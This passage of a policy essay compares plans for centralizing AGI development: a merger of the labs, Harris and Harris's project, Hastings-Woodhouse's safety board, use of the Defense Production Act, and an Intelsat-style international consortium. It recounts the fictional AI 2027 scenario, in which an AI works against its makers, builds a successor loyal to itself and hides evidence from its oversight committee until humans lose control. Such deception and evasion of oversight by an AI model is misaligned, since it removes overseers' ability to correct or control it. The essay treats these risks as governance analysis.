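This is a convincing reply to anyone who wants private armies to balance each other, but less so to Forethought, because a rival lab can be useful without being able to fight. It can check another lab's model for secret loyalties, provided it understands such models about as well as that lab does. It can also sell competing models to the public, so that no single group has a monopoly on good advice.

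The case for merging the labs depends heavily on how likely AI systems are to escape human control, because each extra project may be another chance for someone to build one that does. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many people in the field do, and concedes that a larger risk could outweigh its concern about power. People who are equally worried about presidents and chief executives could therefore disagree about a merger because they estimate this risk differently.

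### Safeguards for a merged project

If the government merges the labs anyway, Davidson and colleagues want to make the project hard for anyone to take over. They prefer a public-private partnership to nationalization, and would license several companies to adapt the project's models and sell access to them. Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments would oversee the work. Written rules would forbid using AI for the political gain of a person or party. Especially important decisions might need the consent of several senior officials or of the legislature.

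Forethought suggests going further by limiting the project to the early stages of training and to safety testing. Private companies would receive models nearly as good as the best ones, then improve and sell them. The government could also forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. This project would have great power over training but much less over deployment.

Aschenbrenner's plan already includes some of these safeguards, such as private partners, allied governments and a role for Congress. He would have the Senate confirm key officials, while Davidson and colleagues suggest that the legislature might approve removals as well as appointments. Without that check, a president could keep firing the project's directors until he found an obedient one.

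Requiring approval for removals might be difficult in the United States, though. In 1926, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not require the president to get the Senate's consent before firing a postmaster, an executive officer. An approval requirement may be easier to apply to someone who works for a joint venture than to a federal official, which would be an advantage of Aschenbrenner's privatized structure.

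None of the safeguards is as robust as competition, because a government can reverse its own policy. Forethought says it has not seen a plan that comes close to preventing a project from ignoring its checks and balances once the project has enormous power.

### Does the government need the whole industry?

Other critics doubt that the government needs to take over AI development. Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, accepts that AI will advance quickly and matter greatly in war, but points out that tanks depend on electricity, which never had a Manhattan Project. Armies also buy steel, jet engines and computers from largely private industries. They protect their secrets by guarding the last few steps of production, since a country that understands electricity still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints. The Pentagon could similarly use the same AI models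 as everyone else and keep its own additions secret.

Whether this would work depends on how much more is needed to turn the model into a weapon. A new kind of drone probably needs a lot more, but hacking may need very little. A spy who stole a model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack would already have most of the weapon, so the government has reason to protect the weights as well as the last few steps of weapon development.

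But the government could do this without a merger. Aschenbrenner told Patel that "at the very least" intelligence agencies would need to run the labs' security. They could do that at several private companies. Tabarrok therefore seems right that a takeover is not inevitable, even if AI is less like electricity than he supposes.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that describing AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world he forecasts more likely. The commission's call for a national project came later, but that doesn't show that he caused it. Still, officials can read a forecast of what they will do, and it could influence them.

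### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

Aschenbrenner's merger would require labs to give up their independence, and OpenAI once promised something close to that. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if another project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

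The promise applies only if the other project is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" and comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter doesn't limit the promise to private companies, so a government project could qualify. It also doesn't define "assisting", which might mean anything from lending a few researchers to handing over its model weights.

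The charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI would presumably decide for itself, probably through its board, whether a rival met the conditions. It could easily decide that a rival did not, because whether a rival is safety-conscious is a matter of opinion, and OpenAI would never have to step aside while it believed it was ahead.

That board has had competing duties since October 2025, when OpenAI split into a nonprofit foundation and a for-profit company. According to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, the company must consider society's interests as well as shareholders', but its board decides how to weigh them. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI, says that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Most of the people who might order OpenAI to help a competitor would therefore also be responsible for a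 business that would lose money by helping.

The promise probably no longer means much. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the five new principles that Altman (2026) published in April in *Our principles* leave the promise out. Euronews also reported the omission in *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026). Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious problems before going further, but he doesn't say what would trigger this or promise to stop competing. OpenAI (2026) said in its June policy agenda that these principles guide its work.

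Altman's post doesn't mention the charter, so the old promise may formally survive. But OpenAI now speaks more favorably of competition. In its November 30, 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, but they also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The charter gives the government little to enforce, so to bring OpenAI into a merged project, the government would probably have to offer it something or compel it.

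## Plans for a single secure project under direct government control

Aschenbrenner wanted a chain of command for superintelligence but barely described one. Two documents from the following year go further. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) works through the practical problems a national project would have to solve. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security. They spent 12 months on the report and interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers and executives, former special forces operators, data center builders and constitutional lawyers. Most of the interviewees are anonymous and the public version has long passages blacked out, so readers often cannot check the findings.

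In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the US government has already taken direct control of AGI development and looks for ways to make the resulting project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether centralizing is likely or wise.

### An owner that would not run the project

Harris and Harris asked officials in dozens of departments and agencies which part of the government should own a superintelligence project. They concluded that if a single department oversees it, the Department of Energy will probably have to do it. The department has little experience with the supercomputers used to train modern AI, but it has expertise in supercomputing generally, as well as in energy, security and the control of nuclear materials. The National Security Agency, the CIA and others would help. The department could pay a consortium of federally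 funded research centers, a legal category that includes most of the national laboratories, to oversee the work.

Harris and Harris would have the government "own" the project only in a limited sense. It would supervise at a high level and closely monitor security, whether the AI systems stay under control, and the chain of command, while the labs would build the models in a public-private partnership. Most of the specialists Harris and Harris consulted, including some inside the government, doubted that officials could keep up with AI well enough to run such a project day to day. Harris and Harris deliberately don't choose between nationalizing the labs, hiring them under contract and offering them incentives from a distance, because they think any version would face the same practical problems.

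This arrangement would leave the government with formal authority over people who know far more than it does, the situation Aghion and Tirole describe. Harris and Harris say that some labs already use their policy teams to filter what officials hear. They want the project's overseers to talk to technical researchers directly and constantly. Such contact seems a better remedy than giving the overseers more legal powers, because it addresses the information gap itself.

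The government and private investors would also split the costs. Cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending, and Harris and Harris doubt that the government could pay for everything. Investors would keep funding more capable models and receive profits from those that the project could sell securely. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have less reason to fund. If the labs merged, the partners could divide the revenue according to each company's value at the time.

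This would give investors a strong interest in deployment, since they would earn nothing from a model the project kept secret. Harris and Harris don't say whether investors would also get a vote.

### Bringing in the researchers

Bringing researchers into a secure project may be harder than bringing in the hardware. A senior researcher at a leading lab told Harris and Harris that well over half of the lab's researchers were foreign-born and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals. Former intelligence officials told them that Chinese security services pressure people with relatives or assets in China, including some US citizens, to pass on secrets. Guarding the servers wouldn't solve this because, according to researchers, an expert can explain some of the most valuable training methods to another in ten minutes.

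Harris and Harris, like Aschenbrenner, therefore want intensive vetting and constant monitoring, including inspections of personal phones and laptops. They consider the government's ordinary clearance process too slow and would rely partly on private background checks. An executive order would let labs hire and dismiss people based on the results, which they hope would prevent wrongful termination lawsuits. They would also expand an existing program that helps national laboratories employ foreigners.

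The project would move its research to new sites far from cities, where eavesdropping would be harder. Some researchers wouldn't want to leave San Francisco for a guarded compound. Harris and Harris suspect that many of the best would go anyway because they see superintelligence as a calling. They may be right, but the plan depends on this guess, and they don't estimate how many researchers would refuse to move or fail the vetting.

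Someone who fails would still know the lab's secrets. Harris and Harris acknowledge that the project would face hard choices about such people and mention "executive authorities and other tools" for dealing with them, but the details are redacted, so readers can't tell whether they mean a generous severance payment or something much more coercive.

### Who could refuse a training run

Harris and Harris draw on the command of nuclear weapons for their oversight proposals. They suggest that major decisions, such as whether to begin a training run likely to produce a weapon, should need approval from several leaders, who might be separately responsible for strategy, security and control of the AI. A full-time official would judge the risk of losing control and have some authority over development and deployment. Nobody would be allowed to use a sufficiently persuasive model alone. Researchers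 would be required to report problems and would be legally protected when they did.

Some decisions are too urgent for a committee to make. Nuclear specialists told Harris and Harris that base commanders have the authority to launch in some circumstances, with extra checks, because a response might otherwise come too late. The project might similarly let cyber operators make a narrow set of urgent decisions themselves.

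These checks apply mostly to people below the project's leaders. The official who watches for loss of control would report to those leaders, so he could warn them but would be in a poor position to restrain them. Harris and Harris worry about a political appointee on a four-year term ending up with more power than any leader in history, and they insist that the project must ultimately answer to elected representatives. But they leave the hardest details to the project's designers, including how many people must approve a major decision, which decisions count as major, and how to remove someone whom a foreign power has compromised.

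Hastings-Woodhouse answers more of these questions. She wants Congress to create a civilian board of technical experts whose decisions bind the project, and she models it on two bodies that oversee nuclear safety. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has up to five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The law requires them to be respected experts, but they can only make recommendations to the Energy Department. The new board would have similar expertise but could issue binding rules, as the five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can.

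The project would need the board's permission at several points:

- before it begins a large training run
- after the main stage of training, before the team refines the model
- before anyone uses the model inside the project
- whenever the team wants to give the model access to more systems, data or computing power

Each time, the project would wait until the technical team presented evidence that going ahead was safe and a supermajority of the board agreed.

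Stopping a training run would be much easier than starting one. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run through a senior colleague on duty, who would stay away from the model so that it couldn't manipulate him. Staff might have an hour to justify the halt in writing. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would have the final say on whether to resume. The president could also order a halt, but only through the person on duty, because the data center would have no connection to outside networks. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a saboteur could abuse the staff's right to stop work, but thinks requiring higher approval after the first hour would limit the damage.

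The board would judge whether a model was safe, but the government's policy officials would still decide how to use it against an adversary or in negotiations. A separate division would help them by tracking Chinese progress and preparing for crises. She keeps that division apart from the people building the models, who might otherwise exaggerate the Chinese threat to justify going faster. She concedes that safety and strategy can't be fully separated. A board member who believes that China is two months behind will probably accept weaker evidence of safety than one who believes it is two years behind.

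A bigger gap is that Hastings-Woodhouse describes how members would join the board but not who could fire them. In June 2025, President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners, who said he was given no cause. A president who could fire AGI board members in the same way could change how the board votes without changing the law.

### Where the plans expect trouble

Harris and Harris think a project could fail because an enemy steals or destroys its work, the AI escapes control, or the people in charge abuse it. They expect these problems to come in quick succession, since a system valuable enough to steal may soon be too capable to control. The safeguards therefore have to be in place early.

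In November 2024, they visited a large AI data center with former special forces operators. One operator estimated that an attack costing about $20,000 could destroy a key component of the facility, which had cost about $2 billion. The site's own security lead thought repairs would take six months to a year. Blocking this attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, but other weaknesses are much harder to fix. Some essential components come only from Chinese suppliers, and several teams that had studied whether an existing data center could reach the necessary security standard had tentatively concluded that it couldn't.

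The evidence on loss of control is weaker. Harris and Harris spoke with 12 current or former lab researchers, whose typical estimates of the chance of losing control of a superintelligence ranged from 10 to 80 percent. These estimates show that the researchers take the problem seriously, but the range is too wide to show much about the size of the risk. Harris and Harris are optimistic that a project could solve the problem well enough, and they want the government to keep the option of not building superintelligence.

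They also call for the United States to actively delay China's progress, with offensive operations from the first day. This would be difficult to combine with restraint, because a government that was sabotaging Chinese data centers would struggle to persuade Beijing that it had stopped its own program and wanted Beijing to stop too.

Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a project that followed her plan would probably have to pause, because researchers don't yet know how to write a convincing safety case for a model far more capable than today's. She accepts this, but a government that took over AI development to beat China might not, and it would then have an obvious motive to weaken or ignore the board.

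### A legal route without nationalization

Hastings-Woodhouse also sketches how a president might centralize AI development without buying the labs. The route uses the priority and allocation powers of the Defense Production Act (DPA), roughly as follows:

1. The government uses a priority order to make a lab or cloud company accept a contract for AI work.
2. The president then uses the allocation power to direct chips, cloud services and data centers to that work.
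3. The project takes so much of the country's compute that nobody else has enough for a frontier training run.

The other labs would keep their shareholders, staff and existing model weights, but they would lack the means to train new models. Hastings-Woodhouse describes this as a de facto ban on outside training runs, which could have much the same result as nationalization.

Using the DPA has practical limits even if it is legal. It could stop rival labs from training new models, but it wouldn't give the project their researchers or their weights. It would give the project existing data centers, but Harris and Harris think nobody can make those secure enough. The DPA is therefore better suited to stopping rival labs than to building the kind of project they want.

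The plan's legality is disputed. Hastings-Woodhouse says that a literal reading of the act appears to permit it, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. One difficulty is that the act lets a president control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. He must also find that the government can't otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting that market. Advanced chips might well count as scarce and critical. But a project that needs a third of the country's chips doesn't obviously need the rest, and if the real purpose is to stop competitors from training, a court might see the order as industry regulation presented as a defense measure.

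A February 2026 Supreme Court ruling gives the labs some encouragement. The Court held that a 1977 emergency law, which lets the president "regulate" imports, doesn't let him impose tariffs. This suggests that the justices may be reluctant to find a huge economic power in a few general words. But the DPA is a different statute with a closer connection to defense, where judges often defer to the president. The government's 2026 threat to use the DPA against Anthropic concerned a single company, so it didn't settle whether the act could centralize an industry.

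The older and more famous limit comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman expected a strike to stop steel production and ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The secretary asked the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. The companies sued, and about eight weeks after the seizure the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. It held that his power to seize the mills had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither gave him that power.

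In that 1952 case, the government conceded that Truman hadn't used the DPA's power to requisition property, and called its procedures too cumbersome for the crisis. That power has since lapsed, so a president who wanted to seize data centers outright today would have a weaker statute than Truman had.

The wording of the DPA matters because of Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown*, which courts still use. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized what he does, and weakest when he acts against its will. If the DPA covers allocating compute to one project, the president's power is at its greatest. If it doesn't, a lab's lawyers could argue that his power is near its weakest, because Congress once allowed the government to take property under the act and then let that permission expire.

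The president could avoid most of this uncertainty by going to Congress, which other parts of these plans require anyway. Only Congress can give Hastings-Woodhouse's board its legal authority or provide the flexible long-term funding that Harris and Harris want. But a president could sign a DPA order in a day, while a law creating the board might take months or years, so the project could have the country's compute long before anyone in it had the power to refuse a training run.

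A court might also act too late. When Truman lost, the companies got their mills back in much the same condition. But if the government held a data center for eight weeks, it could finish a training run in that time, and a judge couldn't undo the run by returning the data center.

### How *AI 2027* imagines the takeover

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote the best-known account of this kind of consolidation, *AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence. They wrote it as a forecast, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and say it isn't a recommendation. At publication, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, although their median estimates were somewhat later. The story is useful here because it depicts specific meetings and votes that affect who has control, but it isn't evidence that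 any of them will happen.

In the story, the fictional companies OpenBrain and DeepCent lead the American and Chinese AI industries. By August 2027, AI systems are doing most of OpenBrain's research. The White House draws up a plan, which it keeps in reserve, to use the DPA to take data centers from the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 percent to 50 percent, compared with 10 percent for DeepCent. In a note, Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that this would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted.

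In October, a whistleblower leaks a memo suggesting that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is working against its makers. The government responds by expanding its existing contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee, which includes several government employees alongside OpenBrain's leaders. Congress has issued subpoenas but doesn't create the committee or vote on its members. The government seems to have the formal power to remove the chief executive, and the White House considers replacing him with someone it trusts. It backs off when employees protest, because it needs them.

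The story then splits into two endings. In the first, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself. The successor learns what evidence would worry the committee and makes sure the committee never sees any. The authorities keep their right to approve important decisions, but they almost always do what the AI recommends. The AI is like Aghion and Tirole's better-informed subordinate, except that no superior can check it. Humans eventually lose control for good.

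In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds a safer but weaker system, which lets DeepCent catch up. The government then uses the Defense Production Act to protect the reduced American lead. After negotiating with the other companies, the president shuts down the AGI projects of the five that trail OpenBrain and sells OpenBrain most of their compute. OpenBrain ends up with half of the world's compute. Another 20 percent is also American but is too scattered or too important elsewhere to move.

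The consolidation succeeds mainly because the leaders of the losing companies agree to it. They don't sue, and they accept token payments for their compute in return for joining OpenBrain along with many of their employees. Without that agreement, Kokotajlo and colleagues would have had to resolve the legal problems they mention. Real chief executives probably would not settle so easily, since they would be giving up companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars for a share of power in an organization that a rival had built.

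The new leadership consists of chief executives and government officials under the president. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the Oversight Committee in this ending to the "conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, a small group who can shape all later generations as they please. So even in the more hopeful version, a handful of mostly unelected people make the final decisions.

Hastings-Woodhouse's rules would have changed the first vote. She wants independent experts on the board, whereas half or more of the imagined committee's members might be judging their own company's product. She also requires a supermajority to go ahead. If that meant two-thirds, six votes out of ten to keep using Agent-4 would not have been enough, and the project would have had to stop even without a majority for stopping.

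### Whether one project is easier to halt

Some people who fear superintelligence see a reason to centralize development besides winning the AI race. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt, point out that centralizing would make a later halt simpler because fewer developers would have to agree. A single project could halt with one decision, while competing labs would each worry that the others might carry on in secret.

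Hastings-Woodhouse also notes that Anthropic's policy at the time allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious competitor was pulling ahead. A single government project could set one set of safety rules for everyone, at least within the United States, without giving an advantage to whoever ignored them.

This is a good argument about the ability to stop, but it doesn't address Forethought's warning that a project justified as a race with China might be politically hard to pause. *AI 2027* illustrates both possibilities with the same committee, whose vote would have been tied if one member had changed sides. Having only one decision to make is an advantage if the right people make it, but if they don't, there may be no second lab that could act more carefully.

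A halt would also require a way to deal with China. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national laboratory to develop ways of checking whether other countries are keeping an agreement, for example by monitoring chips or energy use. This work would happen outside the secret project so that foreign researchers could help. Harris and Harris support similar research but say the technology is years away, and that no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. By contrast, Kokotajlo has since discussed on a Lawfare podcast a newer scenario in which the United States and China become very open about their AI research to avoid a race.

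If the government used the Defense Production Act to take other companies' compute for the project, it could have trouble sustaining a halt in training. The government would have justified taking the compute by saying that national defense required it. If the project stopped training, thousands of expensive chips might sit idle, and the labs would have a strong case for getting them back. They could then resume training while the government's project stayed halted. To make a halt last, the government would probably need a law that limited training runs directly, and such a law could apply whether training took place in one project or at several labs.

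### How the two blueprints answer the five questions

| Control question | Harris and Harris | *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the compute? | Unclear. They want new, secure data centers, with private investors paying much of the cost. | Unstated. The legal route gives the government control of compute without requiring it to own any. |
| Who starts and stops training? | Several leaders approve major training runs. The number and the voting rule are open. | The board approves large runs. Technical staff and the president can halt them, and the board has the final say on resuming after a staff halt. |
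| Who holds the weights? | The project guards them, but the owner is unstated. | The project guards them, but the owner is unstated. |
| Who decides on deployment? | Project leaders, by implication. They would sell models that they considered secure. | The board approves use inside the project. Policy officials decide on strategic use. Public release is mostly left open. |
| Who appoints and removes the leaders? | Unstated, except that leaders must answer to elected representatives. | The president would probably nominate board members and the Senate confirm them. Removal and the choice of a project director are unstated. |

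Leaving control of the weights unsettled could matter most under Harris and Harris's plan, because they expect the project to build on what the labs already have. A lab might bring in a model trained with its investors' money, and government-funded researchers might then make it much more capable on a cloud company's machines. All of these partners would have some claim to the improved model, so it would be unclear who held what Hart calls the residual control right.

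## A US-led consortium of governments that contracts with labs

Neither blueprint for a national project says who would own the model weights. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) assigns ownership to a new international organization that the United States would lead and several governments would jointly own. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote it as a tentative research note. He borrows much of the design from Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites.

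### How Intelsat divided control

In the early 1960s, the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why it sought partners anyway. President Kennedy wanted a quick victory in the space race, and his officials wanted American satellites to reach developing countries before Soviet influence did. They expected the alternative to be a monopoly run by the phone company AT&T, which had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The network also needed ground stations abroad, which other governments would have to build or let Americans build.

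A 1962 law set up the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, to build the system with other countries. Comsat was a private company, but the president appointed three of its 15 directors. In August 1964, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the interim agreement that created Intelsat.

Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), members jointly owned the satellites and the equipment that controlled them, in proportion to what each had paid. Each member's percentage of the cost was also its number of votes. Comsat signed for the United States and held 61 of the 100 votes, while Britain had 8.4, and France and West Germany had 6.1 each. (Forethought puts the American share at 60.1 percent, but the treaty lists 61.0.) New members would dilute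 everyone's share, but the agreement capped their combined share at 17 percent, so the American share could not fall below half.

Ordinary matters needed only a simple majority, so Comsat could outvote all the other members combined. Fourteen important matters, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, needed 12.5 votes in addition to Comsat's. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5 additional votes after 60 days without a decision. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 votes between them, so with their support the United States could eventually overrule a united Europe. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

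Comsat also managed the system. It drafted the budgets, recommended the type of satellite, and chose most contractors, although a committee of members had to approve contracts above $500,000. Comsat had the largest vote on that committee and knew the most about what it was voting on, which probably gave it a lot of real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense. It had ordered the first satellite before the agreement existed. That satellite was launched in 1965, and Intelsat's network covered every continent by 1969.

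### How the United States lost its majority

European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. They accepted American dominance partly because the 1964 agreement was temporary, and they expected to bargain from a stronger position later. The permanent treaty took effect in February 1973, and its text is in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

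The new treaty capped any country's voting share at 40 percent, however much it used the system. Important decisions now needed two-thirds of the votes, from at least four members of the board of governors. The United States could still block a measure under that rule, but a measure could also pass if all but three governors supported it, whatever their voting shares. On a board of about 20, the United States therefore needed at least three allies to block a measure that all the other governors supported. The treaty also ended Comsat's management contract after six years and handed its work to a director general. The board appointed the director general, and an assembly with one vote per country confirmed the choice.

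Intelsat shows that the United States has sometimes shared control of an important technology that it could have kept to itself, but it is weaker evidence about AGI. Armed forces built their own satellites, so sharing the commercial network did not mean sharing a weapon. Forethought concedes that AGI's military uses will matter much more, and suggests limiting full access to a few close allies. The US government also had a monopoly on American rockets in the 1960s, while private companies own almost all of today's AI chips.

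### Who would join and what they would own

MacAskill's project, "Intelsat for AGI", would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, host essential parts of the chip supply chain. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group so that China can join more easily. Both could join later as ordinary members.

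The United States would own 52 percent of the project, and the other eight founders would together own 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that don't attack members or train very large models without permission. Half of that would be divided equally and half by population. Later members could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Companies could buy shares too, but only countries would get votes.

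Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day, should make the plan easier for Washington to accept and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. Aschenbrenner also wanted a coalition of democracies but did not work out its voting rules.

### What the United States could decide alone

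Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority. The draft treaty in the note's appendix lists the major ones, which include:

- which lab gets the contract
- limits on the written principles that guide the AI's behavior
- when to deploy a model or publish its weights
- whether to give a company the right to sell the technology
- whether to amend the treaty

For these decisions, the note's main text requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine), but its draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes.

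Suppose the board is voting on whether to deploy a new model. The table assumes that every ownership share carries a vote and that the eight smaller founders split their 15 percent equally, which MacAskill does not specify.

| Who votes yes | Share of votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision, main text | Major decision, draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
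| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| United States and all eight other founders | 67% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| United States and seven other founders | 65.1% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| United States and later members with 15% | 67% | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The United States could block any decision and make ordinary ones alone. To deploy the model, it would need almost 15 percent more of the vote, which would require the support of every other founder or some support from later members.

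If China bought 15 percent, as in the last row, the draft treaty would let the United States and China deploy the model over the objections of all eight democratic allies. They could also amend the treaty. Under the main text's rule, any four founders could stop them.

Non-voting shares could also let the United States make major decisions alone under the draft treaty. If companies bought the whole 23 percent on offer, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 percent of the votes, which is enough to do so. The same might be true at the start, before anyone had bought the 23 percent. The treaty could avoid this by counting every share in the total, but the draft doesn't specify how to count them. The requirement for six founders is therefore essential if allies are to check Washington, and it should be in the treaty.

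Like the first Intelsat agreement, this one would be temporary. Members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But Intelsat's other members gained bargaining power as their technology caught up, whereas AGI might leave the United States further ahead. Forethought acknowledges in its 2025 report that a country whose lead is growing has less reason to commit to giving up influence later.

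### How the design answers the five questions

**Compute.** Half of the project's data centers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, in case the United States tried to take over the data centers after building AGI. MacAskill doesn't say whether one country could use a kill switch alone. If it could, New Zealand could stop a training run that every other member supported. If several countries had to agree, American forces might take control of the data centers before they agreed.

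The newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, acknowledges in footnotes that Washington might not accept kill switches at all. It suggests that each founder could instead own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only those. This threat would be weaker, but more believable coming from a small country.

Under the draft treaty, members could not use more than 10^27 arithmetic operations to train a model without the project's approval. A run of that size would take about 290 days on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second. Inspectors would also check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. Labs could therefore still train large models for other purposes, although the note's summary describes the rule more broadly as a ban on all frontier training outside the project.

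The project's own training runs are not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently start or stop them alone, though it would have to follow a safety policy passed with two-thirds of the votes. Allies would help write the rules for training but, unlike the expert board in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, would have no vote on a particular run.

The project would own the models and its other intellectual property. In Hart's terms, it would hold the residual control right, and the lab would have only the rights in its contract. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder one part, so that nobody could unlock them unless six of the nine agreed.

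One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing. The project would draw a random polynomial of degree five, a curve that takes six points to determine, and use the height at which it crosses the vertical axis as the encryption key. Each founder would get a different point on the curve. Any six founders could reconstruct the curve and find the key, while five would learn nothing about it. The method protects a stored model much better than one in use, because the project would have to unlock the weights to use the model, and whoever ran the machines at that moment might be able to copy them.

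**Deployment.** The founders' strongest check on Washington is over deployment, since deploying a model and publishing its weights are both major decisions. The founders would also set limits on the AI's guiding principles, which should prevent it from being loyal to one country or person. This addresses the danger of secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe, if someone can verify that the model follows the principles.

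**Leaders.** MacAskill doesn't say who would run the organization or how members could remove that person. Neither choice is on the list of major decisions, so the United States could probably make both on its own. The contractor's chief executive would presumably still answer to the lab's own board. Members could threaten to hire another lab, but that is a major decision, so the United States could protect a lab it favored by voting against any replacement.

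### What the lab would keep

MacAskill names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors. The project might pay for training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, partly to attract these labs. A contracted lab would presumably keep its employees and methods, and it would make the many technical choices involved in building a model.

The draft AGI treaty has no equivalent of Comsat between the board and the lab, so the governors would depend heavily on the lab to understand what they were voting on. The 1964 Intelsat agreement partly addressed this problem. Comsat had to give any committee member the information he needed to do his job, and technicians nominated by the members helped assess satellite designs. The draft treaty has no similar provisions for the contractor, though they would be easy to add.

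### Who would get the profits and the models

Members would receive profits in proportion to their investment and would be allowed to buy the most advanced chips. Companies and individuals who owned shares would also receive profits. The note doesn't specify what the contractor would earn beyond its contract, but the board could give it the right to sell some of the technology.

Countries in good standing that didn't join would get some of the profits and could pay to use the models the project made available. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. These terms would give outsiders a reason not to race to build AGI themselves or steal the project's model weights, but the promise about sovereignty would be hard to enforce against a project that had superintelligence.

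### Comparison with the alternatives

Forethought compares the plan with a US-only project and with regulated private development. MacAskill thinks a coalition would be less likely than a US-only project to lead to dictatorship, because each country would fear domination by the others and demand checks. He thinks it would also be more legitimate and more likely to share benefits. Pooling resources might give it a larger lead over rivals, and so more time to pause. But it would probably be more bureaucratic, and could fall behind or make incompetent decisions that led to an AI takeover. Having more participants might also make secrets harder to keep.

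MacAskill compares the consortium with regulated private companies and weighs mostly the same tradeoffs as in the debate over merging the labs. The consortium would improve security and reduce racing, but it would also concentrate power and slow innovation. Allies would limit the concentration of power only as far as the voting rules let them. They might stop a president from deploying the model to seize power, but they could do little about ordinary decisions that helped him prepare.

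MacAskill tentatively prefers an international project to both alternatives. He also prefers it to a project led by the United Nations, which he considers less feasible. He has since become more hesitant, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI systems behave as intended. He also expects AI that improves its own software to speed up progress less dramatically than he once did. Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue the research. Another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, has suggested opening investment in AGI companies to people around the world instead.

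### Why Washington might agree

The plan would let the United States share costs with the other members. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If members paid for such a run in proportion to their shares, the United States would owe $520 billion and the other founders $150 billion. He doesn't say who would pay for the shares reserved for countries in good standing. The United States would also get more secure access to foreign researchers and chip equipment.

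Allies could also apply pressure. MacAskill suggests that they form a coalition before negotiating, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. They could then threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival project. The Netherlands has particular leverage because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that nobody can currently replace. But leaving out Taiwan weakens the coalition, because its chipmaker TSMC is just as hard to replace.

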